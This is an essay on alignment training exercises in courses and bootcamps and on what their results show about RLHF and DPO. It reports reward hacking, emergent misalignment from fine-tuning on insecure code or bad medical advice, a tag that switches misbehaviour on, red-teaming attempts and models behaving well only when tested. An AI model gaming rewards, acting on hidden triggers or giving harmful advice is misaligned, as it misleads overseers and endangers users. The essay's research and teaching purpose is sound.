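# How hands-on training shapes what new practitioners believe about alignment techniques

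## Safety fine-tuning, its exercises and what "works" can mean

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model to make its behaviour safer or closer to what people want. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Newcomers to the field often encounter it through exercises in a notebook, a document that combines explanation with runnable code. They train a small model for a few minutes or hours and compare its scores before and after training. If the score improves, most people will say that the technique works. But "works" can mean several different things, and an exercise may support one of these claims without testing the others.

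### What the training changes

A language model works with text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns probabilities to possible next tokens based on the ones before, and it produces an answer by repeating this step. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. The result is a base model, which does little beyond continuing the text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows a large base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and ends with calendar trivia and scraps of web pages. A model that has gone through the later stages of training gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

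Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those later stages. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token. This is the same task as before, on a much smaller and better chosen body of text. For safety, they add harmful requests paired with refusals.

Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Preference data therefore consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a human labeller or, often these days, by another AI. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, one that names Rayleigh scattering and one that trails off into "and stuff".

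A reward model turns such choices into a number. It is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers matches the chance that a labeller would prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%.

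Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. The fine-tuned model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without constraints, this eventually goes wrong because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". The score can keep rising while the answers become long-winded or flattering, or while the model starts refusing innocent questions such as how to kill a Linux process.

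The usual defence is a KL penalty, a cost added during training that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers written by the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the new model than under the starting one. The number β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. With a high β the model barely changes, while a low β lets it drift far in whatever direction raises the reward. Lambert treats the penalty as the main protection against over-optimisation but still regards over-optimisation as a basic tension in all training on preferences.

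Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula but trains on preference data without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it compares the new model with the starting model and trains the new model to shift further towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches roughly 80% or more of the final performance and is far simpler and cheaper to run, which helps explain why it appeals to people who set homework.

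In exercises, whether the answers are any safer is often decided by a model judge, a language model that labels another model's answers, for example as safe or unsafe. In Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025), an optional university assignment, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) labels the answers of one with 8 billion. The course staff call this an "imperfect proxy" for human raters, though it spares people from reading dozens of unpleasant exchanges. They ask students to look for labels they disagree with.

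Scores also depend on chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or in sampling, such as the order in which the model sees its training examples or which of several likely words it picks next. Two learners who run the same notebook on the same data with different seeds can get different scores.

### Where people do the exercises

The available figures come almost entirely from organisers and course platforms, and they describe very different audiences.

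The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a four-to-five-week programme in London, is the bootcamp for AI safety careers that other organisers most visibly copy. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 run, up from about 370 for the previous one. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. ARENA (2026) advertised about 30 places for the next run, in October and November. Early in the programme, participants spend most days programming in pairs through structured exercises. The week on reinforcement learning covers RLHF, which the organisers describe as the dominant alignment method in use today.

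The programme itself is small, but its notebooks are used well beyond it. Anyone can study them online, and ARENA runs a chat group for people who do so alone. *New ARENA material* announces further sets of exercises, each with one or two days of work. Other bootcamps also use the material. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people at a time, and *Reflections on ML4Good*, by a participant in its 2024 German camp, describes the technical half as a curated subset of ARENA. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says ML4Good reaches 250 students a year. In Oxford, OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* used ARENA content in a two-week course in the summer of 2025. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a Finnish bootcamp for 12 people that built five remote weeks on the same curriculum. A handful of authors therefore decide, for many classrooms,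 which model learners use, which score they watch and whether they have to run the experiment twice.

Universities have begun to teach the same material for credit. At Harvard, 274 people filled in an interest form for a graduate seminar on AI safety in autumn 2025, according to the head teaching assistant's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Applicants had to reproduce a published safety result to get in. The class had 65 students, according to its official evaluation (Harvard, 2025). Stanford also requires an application for CS336, the course behind the assignment with the 70-billion-parameter judge, and limits enrolment because of the computing power the class needs.

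Donated or rented computing eases that limit. In UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), groups of four did weekly homework with free access to Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service. In the *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026), from another university course, students use the same service to take a model of about one billion parameters through SFT and then preference or reward training. Students must also work out where alignment helps and where it hurts, which is more than most short exercises require.

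Open online courses are larger by orders of magnitude. Fregly, Barth and Eigenbrode's *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, from DeepLearning.AI and Amazon Web Services, has 436,084 listed enrolments. Vocareum, which hosts its labs, describes a final session in which learners use RLHF to make a model less harmful and measure the model before and after "to gain intuition into the impact of RLHF". Coursera's *Generative AI Advanced Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which includes practice in reward modelling and DPO, has 29,295 listed enrolments. Other notebooks are not attached to a class. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 407* is a single downloadable file that covers SFT, a preference model and reinforcement learning in sequence.

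Enrolment figures count sign-ups, and many people who sign up for an online course never open its last lab. Most of these learners probably want to build products and don't plan to work on safety. The bootcamps train far fewer people but select for those who do, so a mistaken belief picked up there may matter more per person.

Not everyone in the field starts with code. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course covers RLHF in 30 hours of reading, writing and group discussion, and the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022. So many entrants have already read about the technique they test in their first notebook, and they may already have an opinion about it.

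### Four claims in one sentence

Imagine an exercise that takes two hours. The learner starts with a chat model of one billion parameters and 2,000 preference pairs. Every prompt is a harmful request, and each pair sets a refusal, marked as better, against an answer that helps. She trains the model with DPO. Then she tries it on 50 harmful requests from outside the training data, and a model judge labels the answers. It finds 30 of the 50 safe before training and 41 after. She writes in her notes that DPO works. She could mean any of the following:

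1. The code runs.
2. The training metric rises.
3. Behaviour improves on prompts from outside the training data.
4. The method would hold under pressure or in stronger systems.

A student can see that her code runs, because the last cell finishes and there is a new model on the disk. But if she had swapped two columns by mistake and so marked the helpful answers to harmful requests as "better", the run would finish in the same way and nothing on the screen would look odd. Stanford supplies automatic tests with its assignment. Such tests catch many mistakes in a student's functions, but they can't establish that the training made a model safer.

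The training metric in this exercise is a curve that shows how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answers than towards the rejected ones. It starts at zero, because the new model and the starting model are identical before the first step, and then rises. DPO optimises this quantity directly, so a rising curve means that the optimisation worked. The curve would also rise if the preferred and rejected columns were swapped, but the model would then be learning to help with harmful requests. Because the curve plots a difference, it can rise even when the model becomes less likely to give *either* answer. If she had used RLHF, she would be watching the reward score instead, which can keep rising while quality falls.

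The rise from 30 to 41 safe answers out of 50 is the first evidence about the model's behaviour. Swapped columns would probably have lowered the score. But she has more to check before she can say that the model behaves better. She needs to test some harmless requests too, because a model that refused everything would score 50 out of 50. The judge may be labelling answers safe because they open with an apology, whatever comes afterwards. Another seed might also have given 36 or 44. If the improvement holds up under these checks, she can believe it for this model on requests much like these 50.

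The last claim matters most for safety, and she did not test it in her two hours. Pressure could come from a user who rewords a request until something gets through, or who works toward it in small steps over a long conversation. It could also come from someone with access to the model who fine-tunes the refusals away. Stronger systems bring difficulties that a one-billion-parameter model can hardly display, such as carrying out long plans with tools, or recognizing a test and behaving well only then. To support the claim, she would need attacks, larger models and a good deal of other people's research.

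Researchers may also stop at showing that a technique worked, as students can learn to do. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant writes that a lot of AI safety papers have the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked", and sees a role for universities in finding out when such results break.

Failed exercises need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. In *Feedback on Lab 3*, a learner reported restarting the RLHF lab of the DeepLearning.AI course and running every cell in a single pass. The code ran, but average measured toxicity rose from about 0.025 to 0.042. This doesn't show that RLHF fails in general, because a small model, a short run, an unlucky seed or a fault in the notebook could each produce such a result. An exercise like this can't show that the method will work or fail in stronger systems.

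Whether a learner believes too much or too little is a matter of calibration, which is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, then when she says she is 80% sure that an improvement would reappear under a new seed, it reappears about 80% of the time. Her calibration can vary from claim to claim. She may judge very accurately whether her code will run but be far too sure that her model's refusals would hold up against a determined user. Asking her a question as vague as "does DPO work?" would hide that difference.

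Alignment courses have produced little direct evidence about which of the four claims learners come away believing, or whether they are justified in believing it. Organisers mostly ask participants how satisfied they are and how skilled they feel, which doesn't show what they believe about a method. Researchers have studied the question much more closely in science teaching, where students have long spent lab time reproducing results their teacher already knew.

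## Exercises that train a model towards a reward or a preference

What learners do in their exercises determines how far the research on science teaching applies to alignment courses. In the best-known exercises, they either train a model to increase a reward, which a short program or a classifier computes for each answer, or train it on preference data. Some of these exercises are unlikely to produce an unwelcome result. In others, students test the model on prompts from outside the training data and have to look for mistakes in the scoring.

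### Full stops

The RLHF notebook in ARENA's curriculum starts with a toy reward. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues a prompt and is rewarded for the number of full stops in the text. Learners do only the last of the three RLHF steps in Lambert's RLHF Book, optimising the language model against a reward. A line of code replaces the reward model, and no human gives feedback. The exercise therefore needs few resources, and learners can check a score by counting the full stops.

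arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, a third-party study guide to the notebook, has learners practise PPO on a simpler task first. In CartPole, a simulated cart slides left and right to keep a pole upright and earns one point for every step it survives, up to 500. A cart that reaches 500 has succeeded by any standard, because the score measures exactly what the learner wants. When she moves on to language, the algorithm stays much the same but the score loses this property.

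In each round of training, the model writes a batch of continuations one token at a time, and the program counts the full stops in each finished text. This count doesn't show how much each token contributed to the score, so the trainer adds a value head, a small network on top of the language model that estimates the final score at each position. The trainer then calculates how much the estimate changed after each token, using the real score after the last one. Practitioners call these differences advantages. In the guide's example, the model writes three tokens, "Hi", "." and "!". The estimates before them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and the text scores 2.0, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.1 and 1.6. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

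PPO reuses each batch for several updates, so it needs some protection against reading too much into one lucky batch. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the text, and let A be its advantage. The token then contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with an advantage of 1 earns no more credit for becoming 50% more likely than for becoming 20% more likely. Averaging over tokens gives L_clip, the first term in the full objective:

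J = L_clip − c_v · L_value + c_H · H − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

L_value is the squared error of the value head. H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Rewarding higher entropy keeps the model from converging on one kind of output too early. The constants c_v and c_H set the weights of these two terms.

The last term, the KL penalty, compares the current model π with π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model, at every position in the generated text. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the starting model gives them 80% and 20% while the current model gives them 50% each. Then the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22, and the trainer subtracts β times that.

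Some algebra shows why the penalty matters so much here. If training could run to perfection on the simple objective of average reward minus β times the divergence, the resulting model π* would give an answer y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take two continuations that the starting model considers equally likely, one of which has three more full stops. With β = 1, that one ends up e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 the factor is e³⁰, about ten trillion. As β shrinks towards zero, the starting model's sense of what English looks like counts for less and less, until only the number of full stops matters. ARENA's version differs in some details and stops long before perfection, but the pull is in the same direction.

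According to the guide, a model trained without the KL penalty starts producing "U.S.", "Python 2.7.12" and short choppy sentences, and continues until its text no longer reads like language. With the penalty, it can produce more full stops while still sounding like the original GPT-2. The guide calls the first outcome reward hacking, which means maximising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. "Python 2.7.12" does satisfy the reward as written, but the learner also wanted readable text and left that out of the reward. The KL penalty is a rough substitute for the missing requirement.

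Not every learner will see this contrast, because the matched pair of runs, one with the penalty and one without, is optional. The guide requires learners to hand in only passing tests, learning curves from CartPole and one full-stop run. Those who do the optional part keep the starting weights, prompts, seed, sampling settings, text length and training budget the same in both runs. The run without the penalty is a control, so learners can test the penalty's effect in a small experiment instead of only seeing a demonstration.

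This comparison still rests on only one pair of runs. Although the runs share a seed, the two models assign different probabilities after the first update and start to write different texts, so chance could account for part of the gap between them. That hardly matters for a difference as obvious as English versus strings of version numbers, but it could easily mislead a learner who used the same set-up to decide whether β = 0.8 was better than β = 1.

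The guide also has learners read the generated text alongside the reward and the divergence, since "the number going up is only half the story". This is good advice, and it is easy to follow here because GPT-2's failures are so visible.

### Film reviews and toxic summaries

ARENA's next reward is harder to check by eye. A sentiment classifier, a model that tells favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, scores GPT-2's text on how favourable it sounds. A string of enthusiastic adjectives may score as well as a coherent review.

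Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains open-source training tools, had published much the same exercise earlier. Its notebook starts with a GPT-2 model already trained on IMDb film reviews, prompts it with the first few words of a real review and uses PPO to reward favourable continuations. Hugging Face supplies the model, the classifier, the reviews and the settings. At the end the learner gets a table of a few review openings, the model's continuations before and after training, and the classifier's score for each continuation. Nobody grades the result, and the exercise has succeeded if the average score has gone up.

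Showing that the code runs was more impressive at the time than it looks now. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were still struggling to build open-source replications of RLHF, and that most models described as aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Hugging Face's newer LLM course teaches group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the group average, so it needs no value head. In the course's short practical exercise, learners train a 135-million-parameter model to write answers close to a fixed length. They can easily check the length themselves, but here too the main sign of success is a rising reward curve.

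The trouble with classifier rewards is clearer when the classifier is supposed to measure safety. In the RLHF lab of the DeepLearning.AI course, learners train a model to write less toxic summaries, using a hate-speech classifier to supply the reward. In *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, a post on the course forum, a learner reports that average toxicity fell by 10% and then looks at the pair of summaries with the largest difference in reward, about 0.6. Before training, the model wrote that Alice couldn't visit her mother because of an illness. Afterwards, it wrote that Alice couldn't visit a Mrs. Brown because her mother was ill.

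Neither summary contains anything hateful. They differ on whom Alice was going to visit, which is irrelevant to what the classifier measures. The learner wonders "whether the training was useful at all" and suspects a form of reward hacking despite the KL penalty.

One pair of summaries can't settle that, but there is a plausible mechanism. If most of the summaries were as harmless as this one before training, much of the available reward would come from small differences in the classifier's scores for harmless sentences. A model could earn that reward and lower the average toxicity score without becoming any safer. A better test of this lab would start with toxic text.

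An exercise by walkinglabs, which publishes open course material online, uses a deliberately bad reward. The reward favours long answers, lists and stock polite phrases, and learners watch the score climb as the answers get worse. They also learn which other measurements would have warned them. walkinglabs includes the exercise because, it says, training curves "usually look beautiful", which makes the problem easy to underestimate. I expect the exercise to be worth an hour of anyone's time, but learners know from the start that the reward is flawed. They practise watching a failure they expect, which is easier than noticing one in a reward they trust.

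### Stanford's safety supplement

The supplement to Stanford's assignment is much larger, and fewer students now have to do it. In Stanford CS336 (2024), the whole fifth assignment was about alignment, and students annotated training data and implemented RLHF. In Stanford CS336 (2025), the required part was training models to reason about maths problems, and safety alignment became an optional second part. The 2026 course page describes the optional part in the same words. A student can therefore complete the assignment, "Alignment and Reasoning RL", without training a model to refuse a request.

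Students who take the option start with Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta. Stanford supplies the model, datasets, prompts, automatic tests and scripts that run the judge model, Llama 3.3 70B. Students write the data loading, the training loops, the DPO loss and the code that extracts answers. They may not use ready-made training tools.

Students measure the base model, then fine-tune it for one pass over a mixture of UltraChat-200K (a large set of chat conversations) and SafetyTunedLlamas (safety examples). The course staff estimate that this takes 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Students hand in a description of their set-up, a learning curve and the final loss on held-out data, and then measure the model again.

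Students reach DPO only after this. The preference data comes from Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. Each entry has two conversations that begin with the same prompt, and a human annotator has marked one as better. Anthropic deliberately let the annotators decide what each word meant. Before training on the data, students read three random "helpful" examples and three "harmless" ones, describe how the chosen and rejected answers differ, and say whether they agree with the annotators. Six examples are a small sample, but comparing them shows students that the labels record somebody's opinion.

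The DPO loss follows from the formula for the perfectly trained model π* in the full-stop exercise. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains can serve as a loss for the model π in training:

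loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and π_ref is the student's own fine-tuned model, frozen before DPO begins. During training, the student only has to compute how probable two given answers are under two models, without generating any text.

The loss values are hard to interpret at first. Before the first update, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to about 0.626 with Stanford's suggested β of 0.1. But doubling the probability of a 100-token answer takes an average rise of only 0.7% in the probability of each token. A student can't tell from either figure whether the model's own answers will change.

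Stanford recommends a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of one in a million. According to Lambert, people did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn of 2023, some months after the DPO paper. Students who start with data and settings already known to work skip that search, which is one reason a successful first run is weak evidence about the method.

During training, students track "classification accuracy", which is how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, on about 200 held-out pairs. They keep the version with the highest accuracy. DPO's implicit reward depends on the ratio between the model's probability for an answer and the starting model's, but this simpler measure leaves out the starting model. It also favours short answers, because every additional token lowers the answer's total probability. A model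 can therefore get many pairs right before DPO has taught it anything, so a student needs to record the accuracy before the first step to know what the training added.

#### Four tests

Students run four tests on the base model and repeat them after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

| Test | What the model gets | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Share of correct letters |
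| GSM8K | School maths problems in words | Share of correct final numbers |
| AlpacaEval | General requests to a chatbot | Share of answers that the judge prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly harmful requests | Share of answers that the judge labels safe |

These tests are far better than a reward curve because the safety prompts lie outside the training data, and a model that refused everything would do badly on the other three tests. Stanford has students repeat MMLU and GSM8K after DPO to look for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by alignment. For AlpacaEval, students also report a length-controlled score, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

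The model answers with greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most probable next token. Running a test twice on the same model should therefore give nearly the same answers, which makes bugs easier to find. This consistency can also make a score look more reliable than it is, because greedy decoding removes only the randomness of sampling. The score still depends on chance in the training run and in the choice of test prompts. With 100 prompts, the choice of prompts alone can move a score by several points.

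Comparisons with the base model have another weakness. The student's code may mark a base model's correct answer to an MMLU question as wrong because it can't parse the answer's format. Stanford has students report how many answers failed this way before fine-tuning, but not after. The prompts may also change. According to the handout, they stay the same for a fair comparison, but students are then told to put the MMLU and GSM8K questions into the format used in fine-tuning. Part of any gain could therefore come from the model learning to write "The correct answer is B" in a familiar template, rather than learning more about the subject. This problem affects the comparison between the fine-tuned model and the DPO model less, because both have learned that template.

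#### Disagreeing with the judge

In Stanford's most useful question, students say whether they disagree with the judge. For SimpleSafetyTests, they draw ten random answers that the judge labelled unsafe, describe the kinds of requests that produced them and report any labels they think are wrong. They do something similar for AlpacaEval with answers that lost to GPT-4 Turbo's. Students who have found even one wrong label are less likely to treat the next score as a fact about the model.

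However, if she reads only the answers the judge labelled unsafe, she can find safe answers it mislabelled but not harmful answers it labelled safe. Suppose the judge labels 90 of 100 answers safe. She will read the other ten and miss any harmful answers among the 90, which are the errors that would make a model look safer than it is. Reading five answers from each group would take no more time.

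Stanford also asks students about the judge only for the base and fine-tuned models. After DPO, students write one or two sentences comparing the safety score with the earlier one. This is unfortunate because a new training method may produce new kinds of answers, on which the judge may make different errors.

The order of the work has the same effect on the supplement's red-teaming exercise, in which students deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They choose three malicious uses, try to get the model's help with each one, and report how long they tried and what worked. They attack the fine-tuned model before DPO, so they can complete the exercise without learning whether DPO would help the model resist such attacks. A student who saved her prompts could try them again on the final model in a few minutes. Three failed attacks by a beginner would prove little, but one success would show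 that a good score on direct requests doesn't guarantee a refusal.

None of the written questions requires the safety score to rise. Students earn points for working code, a measurement and a short analysis, so a student who reports that DPO made no difference has still answered the question. But the handout gives students reason to expect an improvement. It introduces DPO as popular for "both its simplicity and effectiveness" and says that models trained with it often match or beat those trained with RLHF.

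### What each exercise tests

The table below refers to four claims by number: (1) the code runs, (2) the training metric rises, (3) behaviour improves on new prompts, and (4) the method holds under pressure or in stronger systems. It includes the CSE 5525 project, which resembles Stanford's supplement but uses a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B.

| Exercise | What counts as success | Claims it tests | Repeated training seeds or error bars |
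| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARENA's full stops, as arena-in-12-weeks sets them | Tests pass and the learner submits a run | 1 and 2 | Neither |
| Hugging Face's film reviews | The classifier's average score rises | 1 and 2 | Neither |
| Stanford's supplement | Working code, scores and a short analysis | 1, 2 and 3, with a brief try at 4 before DPO | Neither |
| *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* | A working pipeline, analysis and an extension | 1, 2 and 3, and part of 4 | Students record seeds but need not repeat runs |

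When the count rises in the full-stop exercise, GPT-2 really is writing more full stops, and no judge's error could have produced the result. But learners measure the change on the prompts they train on, and the behaviour has nothing to do with safety. The exercise gives them good evidence that PPO can train a model to raise a chosen score, though it falls well short of showing that RLHF makes models safer.

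CSE 5525 comes closest to having students test whether a method works at all. Students compare their fine-tuned model with the DPO version on following instructions, safety, maths and code. They must also examine refusals, robustness to adversarial prompts and any new kinds of failure. Doing this correctly and analysing it well earns about 70% of the grade. The rest depends on an extension, such as comparing two methods on the same budget, and the staff give credit for "honest discussion of negative or null results". Students don't need better scores to get full marks, but the staff were also planning a leaderboard, which would give students a reason to pursue them.

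One of the suggested extensions could fill a gap in all of these exercises. Students deliberately add errors to the preference labels and measure how much this affects DPO. If a student reversed a random half of the labels, they would contain no information about which answer was better, so training on them would serve as a control run for DPO. If the safety score rose just as much as with the real labels, the preferences couldn't be the cause, and the student would have to consider others, such as further training on HH text. Comparing the model only before and after DPO can't distinguish between these causes.

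CSE 5525 students must hand in their random seeds, and the staff rerun some of the experiments. A recorded seed helps someone else repeat the same run, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. A student who reports one run per method therefore can't tell whether one method is better or just had a luckier run.

Cost is a reasonable excuse for some of this. Stanford CS336 listed H100 prices of roughly $2 to $3.30 an hour in June 2025, so the 24 hours of supervised fine-tuning would cost a student working alone about $50 to $80. Three seeds would cost about $140 to $240, not counting DPO or the two large processors that the judge needs. She could save most of that by fine-tuning once and repeating only the DPO stage, but she wouldn't learn how much the fine-tuning stage varies. Cost is a poor excuse for running the full-stop exercise only once, because GPT-2 is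 so small. A student can also calculate an error bar for the limited number of test prompts from the answers she already has, without any further training.

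## Exercises that reproduce a known safety failure

In some exercises, learners reproduce a published safety failure by fine-tuning a well-behaved model until it misbehaves. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Harvard used it as an entry test in 2025, and ARENA announced a regular set of exercises on it in February 2026. Learners who train a model with DPO usually expect to see safety training succeed, while in these exercises they see fine-tuning undo it. They can overgeneralise from this result too.

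### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, the user asked for ordinary help, and the answer was code with a security hole and no warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It might suggest that a bored user try expired medicines, or that a user tired of her husband hire a killer. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

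These percentages come from a model judge. Betley and colleagues sampled answers to each question and had GPT-4o rate how harmful they were on a scale from 0 to 100. A similar judge filtered out incoherent answers.

Betley and colleagues also ran comparisons of a kind that most exercises leave out. They trained one model on secure code, and another on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for security holes, for example for teaching. Neither model showed similar misbehaviour. Since the second model was trained on the same insecure code as the one that misbehaved, the code can't be the whole cause. They suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters, because slipping a security hole into a stranger's program looks more malicious than writing one on request.

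Students can fine-tune GPT-4o, a large commercial model, only through OpenAI's paid service. Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect more practical for coursework in *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (2025). In this field, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular fault so that they can study it. Turner's team trained theirs on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports instead of code. According to the *Peer Review File*, the exchange between Nature's referees and Betley's team, up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, with a coherence score above 95%. The effect appeared in chat models with as few as half a billion parameters, which a student can train cheaply, though it was weaker in the smaller models of most families.

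Bad advice also resembles the test more than insecure code does, because several of the eight questions ask for advice, such as how to make a quick buck. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger when the test questions resembled the training data in format. A learner who gets a high rate of misalignment with the medical data has therefore reproduced a somewhat less surprising result than the original.

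### Harvard's entry test

Boaz Barak used this entry test for *CS 2881R*, a graduate course he taught at Harvard in 2025. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he asked applicants from Harvard and MIT to reproduce a variant of Betley's finding, following Turner's work, and submit it as "homework zero" by 4 August 2025. He supplied code and instructions and offered up to $40 towards computing. Submitting the homework didn't guarantee a place.

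Asking applicants to reproduce a known safety failure is a sensible way to find out who can finish a small research project. It is a weaker test of the finding, because the applicants worked with code and a method that other people had already used to get the expected result. The applicants also used Llama 3.2 1B, which is so small that they could easily have dismissed a low rate of misalignment as a result of its size.

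For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as different prompts or another model or dataset. For the final project, they could extend a replication or try something new. They worked mostly in groups of two to four, wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. One group in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) chose another published failure, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a hidden trait, such as a preference for owls, from another model's seemingly unrelated data. Barak writes in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that weekly homework would have been hard to set in a course that mixed technical and philosophical material.

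The head teaching assistant wanted assignments that were hard to do and easy to check, and thought recreating a paper's headline figure fit fairly well. A grader can compare two charts in a minute. But students also have a reason to stop checking once their result is close to the published one. A student who expects 40% and gets 3% will go back through her code, but if she gets 38%, she will probably stop, even if her judge is mislabelling half of the answers.

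The twist partly makes up for this, since students have no published figure to match. A student who repeats an experiment on a second model may also find out where the result no longer holds, and the head teaching assistant saw testing those limits as a job for universities. The twist was also meant, more practically, to make students do more than run an AI coding agent on the original code. The head teaching assistant expected that better tools might eventually make even the twist too easy.

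But a follow-up experiment can also show only that something worked. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students on the course, describe one that Valerio Pepe presented in the first class. Pepe asked whether the effect also works in reverse, so that training on good answers in one area improves behaviour in another. He trained a small model on 6,000 bioethics questions with principled answers, and its alignment score on environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. He then trained the same model on its own answers to everyday prompts with no particular ethical content, and its score on Betley's questions rose from 76.6 to 87.9.

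The everyday result makes the bioethics result harder to interpret. If a model can gain 11 points from training on its own ordinary answers, a 5-point gain after training on bioethics may have little to do with ethics. The two experiments used different test questions, so they can't show whether it does. Pepe could have learned more by also giving the environmental questions to the model trained on everyday answers, as a control.

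### Bad medical advice, then optimism

The same problem arises in a more ambitious project from ARENA, whose participants finish with a week-long research capstone. For their capstone, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues set out to reproduce the failure, extend it and then repair it.

Tennant and colleagues began with GPT-4o and the original 6,000 examples of insecure code. They sampled 30 answers to each of the eight questions, 240 in all, and used o4-mini, another OpenAI model, as the judge. About 6% of the answers, or roughly 14, were misaligned, compared with 20% for Betley's team. Sampling only 240 answers can't explain a gap this large, but the two teams used different judges, and Tennant's team trained with one seed while Betley's used ten. Tennant's team notes the difference in seeds and describes the effect as small.

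Next they trained Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, which had very little effect. They then made a dataset of real medical questions with dangerous, model-written answers, and training Llama on 2,752 of these had a much larger effect. Its answers described humans as temporary and insignificant. It also began to get simple facts wrong, answering that sharks are made of jelly and that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

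The medical data may explain why the errors were so absurd. One training example answers a question about an irregular heartbeat by recommending daily alcohol for depression. A model trained on such pairs could learn to give nonsensical answers as well as malicious ones. The team noticed this connection and suggested that the model had picked up how *overtly* wrong the training answers were.

They also tested whether a tag in the prompt could switch the bad behaviour on. They trained GPT-4o on 3,000 insecure answers with one tag and 3,000 secure answers with another. With the insecure tag, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With the secure tag, it did no better than the original model, perhaps because the original already did so well that there was little room to improve.

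The repair rested on an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that models may behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text predicting they will. If so, optimistic text about AI might make them behave better. The team took six optimistic essays, starting with *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and had a model turn them into 1,600 questions and answers. They trained the misaligned Llama on this set four times over. Its misalignment on the eight questions fell "essentially to the original levels", and its factual errors fell back too. The model trained on insecure code changed little, but it had hardly been misaligned before the repair.

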